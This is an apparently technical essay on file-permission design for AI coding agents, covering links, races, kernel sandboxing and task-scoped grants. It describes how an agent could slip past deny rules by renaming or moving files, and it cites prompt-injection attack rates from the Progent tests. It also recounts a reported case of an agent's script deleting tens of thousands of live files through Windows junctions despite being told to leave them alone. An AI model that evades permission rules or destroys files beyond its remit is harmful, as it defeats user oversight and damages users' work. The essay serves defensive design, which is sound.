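A Unix folder lists file names, each with an inode number that identifies a stored file. The inode records the file's owner, permissions, size and position on the disk, and the inode and the contents together make up the file object. To open `src/auth/login.py`, the operating system looks up `src` in the current folder, then `auth` in `src`, then `login.py` in `auth`. It repeats this lookup every time a program opens the path, so the same path can lead to a different file a minute later.

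Renaming the folder `src/auth`, which holds 12 files, to `src/identity` changes one name in the folder `src`. The 12 files keep their inodes and contents, but their paths change.

Once a program has opened a file, its file descriptor no longer depends on the file's path. If someone renames `login.py` while a script has it open, the script's next write still reaches the same file.

One file can also have several paths:

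- A hard link is a further folder entry with the same inode number. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock LSM*, explains that a file name is local to its folder, so removing a name directly affects only the folder. The file survives for as long as it has another name.
- A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. The operating system reads that path and continues from there. The target can be on another disk, and it can change or disappear without any change to the link.
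- A junction is a Windows folder entry that redirects to another folder on the same computer. It works much like a symbolic link to a folder, but Windows records it differently, so a program that tests only for symbolic links can mistake it for an ordinary folder.

### What each kind of grant covers

A path-bound grant stores a path or pattern and compares it with the path in each request. An object-bound grant stores identifiers for particular files, such as inode numbers, and compares them with the file the request would reach.

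Suppose the user's approval took one of three forms: the exact path `src/auth/login.py`, the pattern `src/auth/**`, or the 12 file objects in the folder at the time. The table shows whether each form would allow an edit to the file in question, assuming the harness compares paths letter by letter and doesn't follow links.

| What happens | Exact path | Pattern | File objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `login.py` becomes `signin.py` in the same folder | No | Yes | Yes |
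| `login.py` moves out, to `src/old/login.py` | No | No | Yes |
| `config/deploy.yml` moves into `src/auth` | No | Yes | No |
| An editor saves `login.py` by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one | Yes | Yes | No |
| `src/auth/shared.py` is a symbolic link to a file outside the folder | No | Yes | No |
| `src/auth/extra.py` is a hard link to a file that also has a name outside | No | Yes | No |
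| `src/old/login.py` is a second hard link to `login.py` | No | No | Yes |
| The agent requests `src/auth/Login.py` on a disk that ignores case | No | Yes | Yes |

A harness can handle the symbolic link by following it before comparing the file's path with the pattern. The real path of `shared.py` lies outside the folder, so the pattern no longer covers it.

Following links doesn't help with a hard link, because it has no stored path to follow, and `src/auth/extra.py` is as much the file's real name as the one outside. The inode records how many names a file has, so the harness could prompt whenever a file has more than one. In some projects this would cause a lot of prompts. The package manager pnpm, for example, often hard-links the files of downloaded packages from a central store to save disk space. An agent that patches a package in one project can change it in every other project that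 uses it.

Disks on Macs and Windows machines usually ignore case, so `Login.py` and `login.py` are the same file there. On most Linux disks they are two files, and a pattern written as `login.py` would cover only the second. A mismatch in an allow rule causes an extra prompt, but a mismatch in a deny rule can let the agent edit a file the user meant to protect. The Git project fixed a flaw of this type in 2014. Git blocked downloaded repositories from writing to `.git/config`, but on a disk that ignores case, a repository containing `.GIT/config` could overwrite the same file.

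### Renames and saves cause opposite failures

Suppose the user approves edits to all 152 files, 12 in the module and 140 that import it, and the agent then renames the module's folder. It corrects the 140 imports with `sed -i`, a command that edits a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. If the tests fail and every file needs a second edit, the user sees 12 more prompts with a path-bound list, because renaming the folder changed the paths of the module's files. With an object-bound list the user sees 140, because `sed -i` replaced each importing file with a new file object.

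Programs save by replacement so that, if the computer crashes halfway, the path still leads to either the complete old version or the complete new one. An object-bound grant that fails after every such save would be hard to use.

Programs differ in what they do with the old object. Some editors keep it as a backup called `login.py~`, and the grant then lets the agent edit the backup but not the code that runs. If the harness holds an open descriptor instead of an inode number, the agent's writes may succeed but go into a file that no longer has a name, and the text is lost when the descriptor closes. Storing an inode number is unreliable for a different reason: a file system can reuse a deleted file's number for an unrelated new file.

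A permission tied to a path stays in force after the folder at that path is renamed. If `src/auth` is renamed, a rule allowing edits to `src/auth/**` matches nothing, but if a colleague creates a new `src/auth` next month, the rule will cover that folder.

Both failures are more serious for rules that forbid access. Suppose a deny rule names `config/keys.env`, and the agent may rename files in `config`. If the rule is bound to the path, the agent could rename the file to `config/notes.txt` and read it there. A rule bound to the file object would still apply after the rename, but the next time the user changed a key in an editor that saves by replacing the file, the rule would protect only the discarded version.

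For source code, the path is usually closer to what the user means than the file object is. Git also identifies files by path, and a user who approves edits to `login.py` almost certainly wants the approval to still apply after an ordinary save. For secrets, the safest deny rule would apply if either the path or the object matched.

### The gap between checking a path and using it

A harness can resolve every link correctly and still approve one file and write to another, because it checks the path first and opens it later:

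1. The agent asks to edit `src/auth/shared/config`, where `shared` is an ordinary folder.
2. The harness resolves the path, finds that it lies inside the repository and shows a prompt.
3. While the user reads the prompt, another process replaces `shared` with a symbolic link to `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds the user's login keys.
4. The user says yes. The edit tool opens the path it was given, the operating system follows the new link, and the text goes into `~/.ssh/config`. This file controls how the user connects to other machines, and it can contain commands to run.

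Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. In an ordinary program the gap between check and use may last a few millionths of a second, but a permission prompt can stretch it to minutes. This can happen without an attacker. Git can store symbolic links, so a user who switches branches in another window while the prompt is open might accidentally replace a folder with a link.

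The Linux kernel documentation warns that enforcing file restrictions from an ordinary program, outside the kernel, can lead to races or to decisions that don't match what the operating system does.

The simplest defence is to resolve the path before checking it. *Permissions and sandboxing* gives students a short function that joins the requested path to an allowed root folder, works out where it leads, and rejects it unless the result is still under the root. In its example, the root is `/repo`, and `/repo/exports/latest` is a link to `/private/payroll`. A check that compared only the text of the paths would accept the request, but the function rejects it. However, the tool opens the returned path after the check, so a link created in between gets through.

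Claude Code resolves the path and then checks it again. According to Anthropic, when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. This should catch the swapped folder in step 3. A very short gap remains if the tool checks the path before opening the file, but not if it opens the file first and then checks what it has opened.

### Opening files from a folder descriptor

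A more reliable method is to have the kernel check and open the file in one operation. Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through a system call, a request from a program to the kernel, described in Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. A harness could use it as follows:

1. When the user approves the folder `src/auth`, the harness opens it and keeps the descriptor.
2. For each edit, the harness gives the kernel that descriptor, a relative path such as `shared/config`, and a flag called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.
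3. The kernel follows the path one part at a time. If any part leads outside the folder, the call fails. The flag also rules out every symbolic link that contains an absolute path.
4. If the call succeeds, the harness receives a descriptor for the file that the kernel has just checked, and writes through it.

A path can include `..`, which means the folder above. If other processes are moving folders during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside the permitted folder, it returns an error and the harness can try again.

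This method also works after renames and after saves that replace the file. The folder descriptor stays valid when `src/auth` becomes `src/identity`, because it refers to the folder itself. The kernel looks up `login.py` by name within that folder each time, so it finds the new file after a replacing save.

A stricter flag, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, refuses any path that contains a symbolic link. An older option checks only the last part of the path, so it would miss a link like `shared` in the middle. Linux man-pages advise against using the stricter flag indiscriminately, because symbolic links are common and refusing them all would break working systems.

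Even kernel developers have found this hard to get right. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had a flag for the same purpose, but a bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that works like the Linux version.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` doesn't detect a hard link to a file outside the folder, since the path never leaves the folder. It also protects only the program that uses it. The harness's edit tool could use it for every write, but a Python script that the agent runs would open files without it.

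Capsicum, which researchers presented in 2010 and FreeBSD has included since version 9.0, applies the same idea to a whole process. When a process enters Capsicum's restricted mode, it loses the permissions it had from the user's account and keeps only the descriptors it already holds, though other processes can send it more. A harness could start the Python script with a descriptor for the module's folder and 140 more for the importing files, and the script could not open anything else. This comes closest to the capability systems that Hardy had in mind. But most existing programs expect to open files by path, so the tests, the compiler and `sed` might all fail until someone adapted them.

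### AppArmor's paths and SELinux's labels

Two older Linux security systems show how path-bound and object-bound rules work in long-term use. Both restrict programs more tightly than user account permissions do, and normally need an administrator to set the policy.

In AppArmor, an administrator writes a profile for a program that lists path patterns and what the program may do with matching files. People can read a profile without special training, and it covers new files automatically. After a rename, the profile applies to whatever is at the old path. The kernel follows any symbolic links before it gives AppArmor the path, so AppArmor checks the path of the target, not the link. A hard link could give a file a second path with more permissions, so AppArmor blocks a program from creating one if the new path would have permissions that the old one lacked.

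SELinux gives each file a label, normally stored with its inode, and its policy sets what each kind of process may do to files with each label. A file keeps its label when someone renames it or moves it within the same disk. This causes a familiar problem on web servers. If an administrator moves a page from their home folder to the web folder, the server can't read it because it still has a home-folder label. Copying the page would have worked, since a new file normally takes its label from the folder it is created in.

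Because of the same default, SELinux's rules usually still apply when a program saves a file by replacing it. The new `login.py` gets the folder's label, which is usually the same as the old file's. A file with a special label would lose it, unless the program that saves the file copies the label across, as some do.

SELinux still relies on paths, because administrators label files using a table of path patterns. They correct the web page's label by running a command that looks up its new path in that table. For an agent, labels would work best for a few files that rarely change owners, such as private keys. Labelling 152 source files for an afternoon's task and then removing the labels would be a lot of administration.

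### Landlock's rule for moved files

Landlock combines the two approaches and lets a Linux program restrict itself without an administrator. The program opens a folder and passes the descriptor to Landlock, which ties the rule to the folder's inode. When a process later opens a file, Landlock checks the rules on the file and on the folders above it, and one rule that grants the access is enough. The rule stays attached to the same folder but covers whatever files the folder contains at the time.

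In the renaming task, a Landlock rule that allows edits in `src/auth` would keep working after the folder was renamed to `src/identity`, and after an editor replaced a file inside it. That rule alone wouldn't let the agent rename the folder, because renaming `src/auth` changes the contents of `src`.

If a file's permissions depend on its folder, a process might gain permissions by moving the file. Suppose an agent may edit anything in `src`, and may move and delete files in `deploy` but not change their text. It could move `deploy/release.sh` into `src`, edit it there and move it back.

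Landlock prevents this by restricting moves and hard links between folders. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the operation fails if it would give the file more access rights in the new folder than it had in the old one. The process also needs a specific right on both folders, which Landlock denies unless a rule grants it. Finally, the process must be allowed to create that type of file in the new folder and, for a move, to remove it from the old one.

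Landlock doesn't require the specific right for renames within a single folder. According to the note in the Linux kernel documentation that introduced the rule, such a rename is "not considered a threat to user data". This exemption is safe for Landlock because its rules never depend on a file's own name. But if a harness has a deny rule on `keys.env`, renaming the file within its folder would be enough to escape the rule.

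"No gain from moving" is a good rule for agents, though it has gaps. The harness can apply it mechanically, whatever the task is for, and never needs to interrupt the user about a move that leaves permissions the same or reduces them.

The agent may be able to copy the file instead, a possibility the Linux kernel documentation mentions. Landlock returns the same error programs get when they try to move a file between disks, and the `mv` command handles that error by copying the file and deleting the original. If the agent can read and delete `deploy/release.sh` and create files in `src`, the text ends up in a new file in `src` that the agent can edit. It can't put the edited version back unless it has the right to create files in `deploy`. In my example it has that right, because it could move files in both directions, so the rule alone wouldn't protect the release script. The rule is more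 useful against hard links, because an edit made through a second name in `src` would change the original file, which an edit to a copy doesn't do.

Some moves also become hard to reverse. Suppose the agent may edit files in `src` but can only read them and add new ones in `archive`. If it moves a file from `src` to `archive` by mistake, it can no longer edit the file, and moving the file back would count as a gain in permissions. The Linux kernel documentation calls folders like this sinkholes and recommends avoiding them by giving each folder its own complete set of rights. For example, it suggests making `~/doc` read-only and `~/tmp` readable and writable, rather than making the whole home folder read-only and adding write access for `~/tmp`.

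Moving a file can make it run automatically, even if its permissions stay the same. If the agent has the same rights in `src` and in a folder of scripts that run at every release, Landlock allows the agent to move a script from `src` into that folder. The script then runs at every release. A harness would need to protect such folders separately, whatever permissions the files had before.

A harness could apply the same principle to its own path rules by giving a moved file only the permissions that both its old and new paths allow. This would be too strict for the renaming task. The user has approved edits in `src/auth`, but no rule mentions `src/identity`, so the agent would lose access to all 12 files halfway through the job.

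It would be better for the harness to update the rule when an approved command renames the folder. The harness could replace `src/auth/**` with `src/identity/**`, as long as `src/identity` didn't exist before and no ask or deny rule covers it. The 12 files would then have exactly the permissions they had before the rename, which satisfies Landlock's condition. The old rule would also be gone, so it couldn't cover a future folder with the old name.

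The Linux kernel documentation lists a bug in Landlock, since fixed, that let programs widen their access by moving or linking files in folders that had become disconnected from their original location. Harness developers who try to track file moves themselves will probably run into similar bugs.

### The files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a live project through Windows junctions. The developer has since deleted the post, and the details below come from press accounts of it. Nobody appears to have confirmed them independently.

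According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led back to the live files.

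TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that 7,332 of them were ordinary files in the old mirror, which the agent meant to delete. The other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

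The project's Git history was inside the live folder, and the script deleted the folders that held its stored objects. Git's index survived and listed 7,221 paths, but Git could no longer supply their contents. TechRadar quoted the developer as admitting to not using GitHub properly. Doing so might have provided a copy elsewhere.

The script had a safeguard against links, but the accounts disagree about why it failed. Centrum.cz says that it guarded against symbolic links, and a junction isn't one. TechRadar says that it protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. If Centrum.cz is right, a test for junctions would have helped, and Python has had one since version 3.12. If TechRadar is right, the script could already recognise junctions, but it needed to avoid entering them as well as deleting them.

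In either case, the script could have prevented the mistake by resolving each file's full path before deleting it and refusing unless the result was still inside the mirror. A file that appeared to be at `mirror\data\prices.csv` would have resolved to somewhere in the live project, so the script would have stopped at the first such file. The course's function for students uses the same check. Counting the files would also have exposed the problem, since the script deleted more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained.

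Claude Code's rules treat junctions as links, but they wouldn't have stopped the deletions, because they don't apply to file operations inside a Python script. The harness could at most have asked the user to approve the script, and a user who read it would have seen a safeguard that looked adequate.

The agent was told to leave the live files alone, which was the right boundary, but nothing enforced it. Operating system permissions would have been more dependable, because Windows checks permissions on the file that a junction leads to. If the agent's account had been able to write to the mirror but only read the live project, the deletions there would have failed whatever the script did. A sandbox could have had the same effect, but only if the live project was outside its writable area.

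### How current agents treat links

When a path goes through a symbolic link or a junction, Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the path it leads to. Anthropic explains that an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If the user allows reading in the project and denies it in `~/.ssh`, a link in the project to a private key in `~/.ssh` is blocked, because the key's path doesn't match the allow rule and does match the deny rule.

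This is cautious in both directions but doesn't cover every case. If one link leads to another, the file rules check only the first link and the final target, whereas the separate deny rules for changing the session's folder check every step. Anthropic describes no special treatment for hard links, and checking the two paths would not detect one.

For writing, Claude Code adds further limits:

- If the requested path is itself a symbolic link, the edit tools refuse to write and direct the agent to the link's target. The agent then has to request the real path, which the user can see in any prompt.
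- If a folder along the way is a link that leads out of the working directory, accept-edits mode no longer approves the write automatically. In auto mode, the user gets a prompt that names the real location, unless an allow rule covers the write. The classifier doesn't decide.
- If a link leads to a protected path that the request didn't name, Claude Code applies the rules for protected paths. Where it would normally consult the classifier, it asks the user.
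- If the harness can't work out where a path leads, for example because two links point to each other, its file tools refuse the operation.

On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a rule that denied access to everything in `/etc` didn't apply if the agent used the `/private/etc` path.

Codex depends more on its sandbox. *Permissions and sandboxing* lists what enforces it on each system: Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux, and on Windows either separate accounts with few privileges or a restricted version of the user's own account. The operating system follows any links before deciding whether to allow a write, so a link from the workspace to an outside folder shouldn't let a sandboxed command write there. But the sandbox doesn't block writes through a link between two folders in the workspace, since the agent may write to both.

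In the renaming task, the agent could easily leave a symbolic link from `src/auth` to `src/identity` to keep old imports working for a while. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user's approval for `src/auth/login.py` would then stop working, because it matches the requested path but not the real one. If the user had approved all 12 files one by one, the agent would need 12 new approvals.

If `src/auth` is a symbolic link to `src/identity`, where the login code is kept, a deny rule such as `Edit(/src/auth/**)` in the project's settings also protects `src/identity` on macOS and Linux. If someone deletes the link, the rule no longer protects anything, and the user gets no warning that the login code is open to edits again.

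## Changes to many files: approving a plan, a batch or a task

Under the principle of least privilege, the user would let the agent edit only the 152 files that the renaming needs, but nobody has the complete list until the work is nearly finished.

### A list that grows during the work

Suppose the agent searches the repository for `src.auth`, which is how most files refer to the module. It finds the module's 12 files and 131 of the 140 files that import it. The search misses five files that use `from src import auth` and four that build the module's name from pieces while the program runs. No simple search will find those last four, so the agent discovers them only when it runs the tests and something breaks. Since a program often stops at its first error, the agent may have to fix one file before it learns about the next.

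A broader search for `auth` would catch the five, but it would also return every file that contains the word "author".

The user can therefore decide early, with little information, or late, when the agent has already done most of the work. Four possible units of approval fall at different points:

| What the user approves | When | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in words | Before the first edit | The approach |
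| A manifest | After the search, before the first edit | The files and operations |
| A staged workspace | After the agent has finished in a copy | The files and their new text |
| A numerical cap | Before the first edit | A number |

### A plan in words

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a plan. Anthropic says that edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before approving it.

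Approving a plan works best for catching mistakes in the overall approach. For example, the agent might propose to leave `src/auth` where it is and add a link called `src/identity`, which would be quick but not what the user wanted. A user who sees this in the plan can reject it in one sentence instead of having to undo a lot of work later.

Approving the plan doesn't turn it into permission rules, though. According to Anthropic, approval ends plan mode and switches the session to the permission mode the user picks. In auto mode, or accept-edits mode if auto is unavailable, the agent can edit most files in the working directory without a prompt, including the 3,848 that the task doesn't need. If the user picks manual approval, the user gets the 152 prompts again.

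More careful wording wouldn't solve this even if the harness enforced the plan. A plan to "update the imports and fix anything that breaks" could justify almost any edit, while a plan to "update the imports in these 131 files" would rule out nine files that the task turns out to need.

### A manifest of files, operations and hashes

A manifest is a list the harness can check. Each line names a file, an operation and a hash of the file's present contents, which changes if anyone changes a single character. A manifest for the renaming might begin like this, with the hashes shortened:

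```
operation   path                         present contents
rename      src/auth -> src/identity     12 files, 5d20...
edit        src/identity/login.py        9b2f...
edit        app/main.py                  41d0...
edit        app/routes/admin.py          e87a...
edit        app/jobs/cleanup.py          c316...
(139 more edits)
```

The login file appears under its new path because the rename comes first. Before each edit, the harness looks for a line with the same path and operation, then computes the file's hash again. If the hash has changed, that line lapses and the harness prompts the user:

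- A colleague's work changes `app/main.py` before the agent reaches it. That line lapses, and the other 143 stand.
- The user switches to another branch. Every line lapses whose file differs there.
- The agent edits `app/routes/admin.py`, a test fails, and it wants to correct its own correction. The line lapses because of the agent's first edit.

The last case would make a strict manifest tiresome to use. The harness can avoid this by storing the file's new hash whenever it carries out an approved edit. The file's line in the manifest then stays valid after the agent's edits through the harness, but lapses if anyone else edits the file.

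This unit suits a mechanical change to files that a search can find. One approval covers 144 operations and opens no extra files to editing. The nine files that turn up later need new lines, and the user may see up to nine more prompts if the tests reveal them one at a time.

However, the hash specifies only a file's text before the edit, so approving the line for the login file also permits an edit that removes the password check. The list is also long enough that users may skim it, so it would help if the harness summarised the routine lines and put unusual ones first, such as the only deletion or the only file that controls deployment.

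### A copy to work in and one difference to approve

With a staged workspace, the agent edits a copy of the project, and the user approves the changes once, at the end. The agent can run the tests in the copy, discover the nine late files and fix them without prompting the user. The user then sees all 152 files with their new text.

Claude Code's cloud sessions come close to this. Anthropic says these sessions approve file edits in advance whichever mode the user selects, presumably because the agent isn't editing files on the user's own computer.

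What the copy contains depends on how it's made. A copy made through Git leaves out changes the user hasn't committed and files Git doesn't track, such as a local `.env` file with passwords for the test database. The tests may then fail for reasons unrelated to the renaming. If the agent writes a new `.env` file to get them working, Git won't include it in the difference, so the tests may pass in the copy and fail in the original. Copying the whole folder fixes both problems, but the comparison may then include thousands of generated files, and links in the copy may lead back to the originals, as the 614 junctions did.

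Code run from a copy of the files can still affect systems outside the copy. If the tests write to a shared database or send email, deleting the copy won't undo that. A staged workspace therefore needs a sandbox without network access, or test versions of the services the project uses.

The user also has to read the changes. Git's default display adds five lines of headings per file and three unchanged lines on either side of each change. A one-line correction therefore takes about 13 lines, and 152 such corrections take nearly 2,000. A user could easily overlook a missing password check in that much text.

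The harness could shorten this by replacing `src.auth` with `src.identity` in a copy of each old file and comparing the result with the agent's version. If the agent did only what the user asked, 143 files match exactly, and the harness can collapse them so that the user reads only the nine irregular ones. If the agent has also removed the password check, the login file doesn't match, so the user reads that too.

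The original can change while the agent works. If a colleague edits three of the files during that time, Git may be able to merge the two versions automatically, but the user will not have seen the merged text. The harness can also use the manifest's hashes to identify the three files it needs to show the user again.

### A cap on files changed or deleted

A user may not know which files the agent will need but still have an idea of how many. The harness could, for example, let the agent change at most 160 files and delete none that existed before the task. Claude Code's classifier has a similar but non-numerical limit. Anthropic says that by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

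Caps are most useful against runaway operations. A cap set just above the number of files in the mirror would have stopped the cleanup script that followed the junctions, but only if the operating system counted the deletions, because the harness couldn't track what the script did. Some of the files deleted before the script reached the cap could still have been live ones.

A cap doesn't limit which files the agent changes, so the agent could damage a deployment script under any cap above zero. The user also has to guess the number. If they had chosen 150, the agent would have stopped two files short of a working program. The cap also has to apply to the whole task. Otherwise, four helper agents with a cap of 160 each could change 640 files between them, and a new session could restart the count.

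Such totals are a kind of aggregation limit, which Surapani and colleagues found to be an unresolved problem. For now, a cap makes more sense as an extra limit on a manifest or a staged workspace than as a separate permission.

### Deriving permissions from the task

Whichever unit the user approves, somebody still has to work out what the task needs. A task-scoped grant covers what one task needs and ends when that task does. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus document through a meeting organised by Singapore. Its companion report advises developers to tie an agent's permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, though it describes its findings on agents as exploratory. Under that advice, Monday's permission to rename the module would end when the renaming was done, even if the same agent fixed Tuesday's bug.

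Enforcing such a grant is easier than working out its scope. In the tests for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task. A service checked every request against the list before carrying it out, and the model could not write or extend the list. The paper states that its system doesn't infer the scope from the wording of a task.

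In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested that inference. The September 2026 evaluation used 600 synthetic task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labeled with the permissions the task needed, out of a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

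The system grants a permission only if the department's ceiling allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination of permissions. To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of that weight. Ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4 percent, and the rules against combinations removed no more.

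The 84.4 percent figure overstates how well the system works, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed as successes. A system that refused every permission would score 100 percent. At the recommended setting, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, or 23 percent once the department ceilings applied.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. None of the six settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples and the same thresholds, left fewer tasks without a needed permission (14 percent), but its precision was only 0.865.

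The evaluation was limited to synthetic, legitimate tasks, so it did not test attacks, and to the same six departments that appeared in training. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse, such as a single permission for reading a database whether the data is public or sensitive. Permission to edit files has the same problem on a larger scale. A classifier could predict correctly that the renaming needs this permission, and the agent could still edit all 4,000 files.

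### Authorizing the exact change

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much narrower kind of permission called PAuth. OAuth, the standard way for websites to let other programs act for a user, typically permits a kind of action, such as making transfers. PAuth would authorize one particular transfer because the user's task implies it.

Their example is the instruction "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". It works roughly as follows:

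1. Both banks receive the user's task. At each bank, a language model translates it into a short program, from which ordinary software derives the requests the bank should expect.
2. Chase expects one payment to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it.
4. Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent requests $101, or a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

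Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 requests that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without asking the user when they were worded as in the original, and all 100 after the researchers made the vague ones precise. One vague task was to update a rent payment, but it didn't include the new rent.

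A harness might borrow the method for the renaming:

```
for each file whose text contains "src.auth":
    allow one edit that replaces "src.auth" with "src.identity"
    and changes nothing else
```

This rule selects files by what they contain, which no path pattern can do. It also specifies the new text, so it would allow the edits to the 143 files that the search found and block an edit that removes the password check. The user would decide on the nine irregular files. Sharma and colleagues tested calls to services, not edits to a codebase, so it is still an open question whether models can reliably write such rules for less regular changes, such as bug fixes, where no formula gives the new text.

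### When the task is ambiguous

Natural language is a poor basis for a grant because it can be ambiguous. "Rename the auth module to identity" doesn't specify whether the agent should also change a database table called `auth_users` or the web address `/auth/login`. If the harness interprets the request broadly and grants permission for both, the agent can break customers' bookmarks to the login page without the user seeing a prompt.

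Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They point out that OAuth grants too much even when a task is clear, and suggest that an agent can restate its understanding of an unclear task for the user to confirm. Separating the two problems is reasonable, but their results cover only some kinds of ambiguity. A system can detect that a rent figure is missing and ask for it, but the web address leaves no visible gap. A model that has misread the task may also restate it in the user's own words, which would hide the mistake.

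A better reply is for the agent to start with the narrow reading and ask the user before going beyond it. The user then doesn't have to foresee `/auth/login` and can decide about it after seeing the actual line the agent found.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. A model writes an initial policy from the user's task, with rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect immediately if it allows nothing that the old one didn't, and otherwise it needs approval.

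In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to post a summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to widen to allow reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that account. A later email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy adds permission for this, the solver classifies the change as a widening, and the approver can refuse it.

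Shi and colleagues measured how often planted instructions succeeded on two sets of test tasks. The rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. For both results, the researchers had every widening of the policy approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5 percent, and having a person review that policy and every widening cut it to zero.

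*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to relax its limits. This remains possible if the system approves looser limits automatically, but if a person has to approve them, the attack also needs that person's approval to succeed.

Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were widenings, so a human approver would have had little to do. The figure may not apply to changes to many files, because the researchers allowed harmless read-only tools from the start and the tasks didn't involve editing a codebase. In the renaming, the nine late files could require nine widenings, or one if the agent collects them first. A long series of small, sensible widenings can also give the agent access to most of the repository, and comparing each policy only with the previous one won't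 reveal this.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a budget for such growth. In their October 2026 design, an agent has a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance, but a ceiling forbids some combinations altogether. Each loan is a lease that expires, and holding it costs budget for every minute it lasts:

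cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Each *w* measures the power of one borrowed permission, for instance 1 to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. Each *h* starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input together with sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things. In that example, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third regardless of the budget.

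The agent sees the costs while it plans, so it has a reason to choose the smaller permission and return it early. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a failing build borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for another six, bringing the total rate to 14 units a minute. The job costs 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

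Parkinson and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration from a short simulation, not as an empirical result. They have no test set, and the first research question they list is whether visible costs would change what agents do. An agent might ignore the costs, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

The example treats writing to a whole repository as one permission, granted in leases of at most 20 minutes. For the renaming, those leases would limit how long the agent could write, but not which of the 4,000 files it could edit. At one edit every 20 seconds, the agent would need three leases to finish.

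The example's numbers would have to change if each file counted separately against the budget. The budget holds 600 units, and the system grants a request only if the budget could cover everything borrowed for ten more minutes. Write access to one file would require at least 30 units, so the agent could hold no more than 20 files at a time. It could keep the exposure small at any moment by working through the 152 files in batches, returning each batch before borrowing the next. But *h* rises with repeated requests, so later batches would use more units even though nothing suspicious had happened.

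If an agent borrows the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the agent's baseline, and the owner decides. The system also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses.

This works only if every route to a resource passes through the component that issues the leases. An agent with an ordinary shell under the user's account could edit files without a lease. Parkinson and colleagues also concede that the budget limits exposure but not harm, because a leak can take seconds. They would apply the ceiling to permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use. In the renaming, permission to delete a file that Git doesn't track belongs in that group, however much budget the agent has left.

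## Who decides whether an earlier approval applies: people, rules and classifiers

On Monday the user approved an edit to the login file as part of the renaming. On Tuesday the agent proposes a different edit to the same file, and somebody or something has to decide whether Monday's answer covers it. The candidates have different information to work from:

| Judge | Information available | Cost of each decision |
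|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own reason for saying yes on Monday, and as much of the new edit as they read | An interruption |
| A fixed rule | The stored rule and the proposed path or command | Almost nothing |
| A classifier | Part of the conversation and the proposed action | A short delay |
| A model that predicts the user's answer | The user's past answers, and often other people's | A short delay |
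| The agent | The whole conversation and every file it has read, including any hostile text | Nothing extra |

The argument for carrying an earlier approval forward depends on why the user gave it, and only the user knows that. The user would therefore be the best judge, provided they read the approval prompts.

### What people catch

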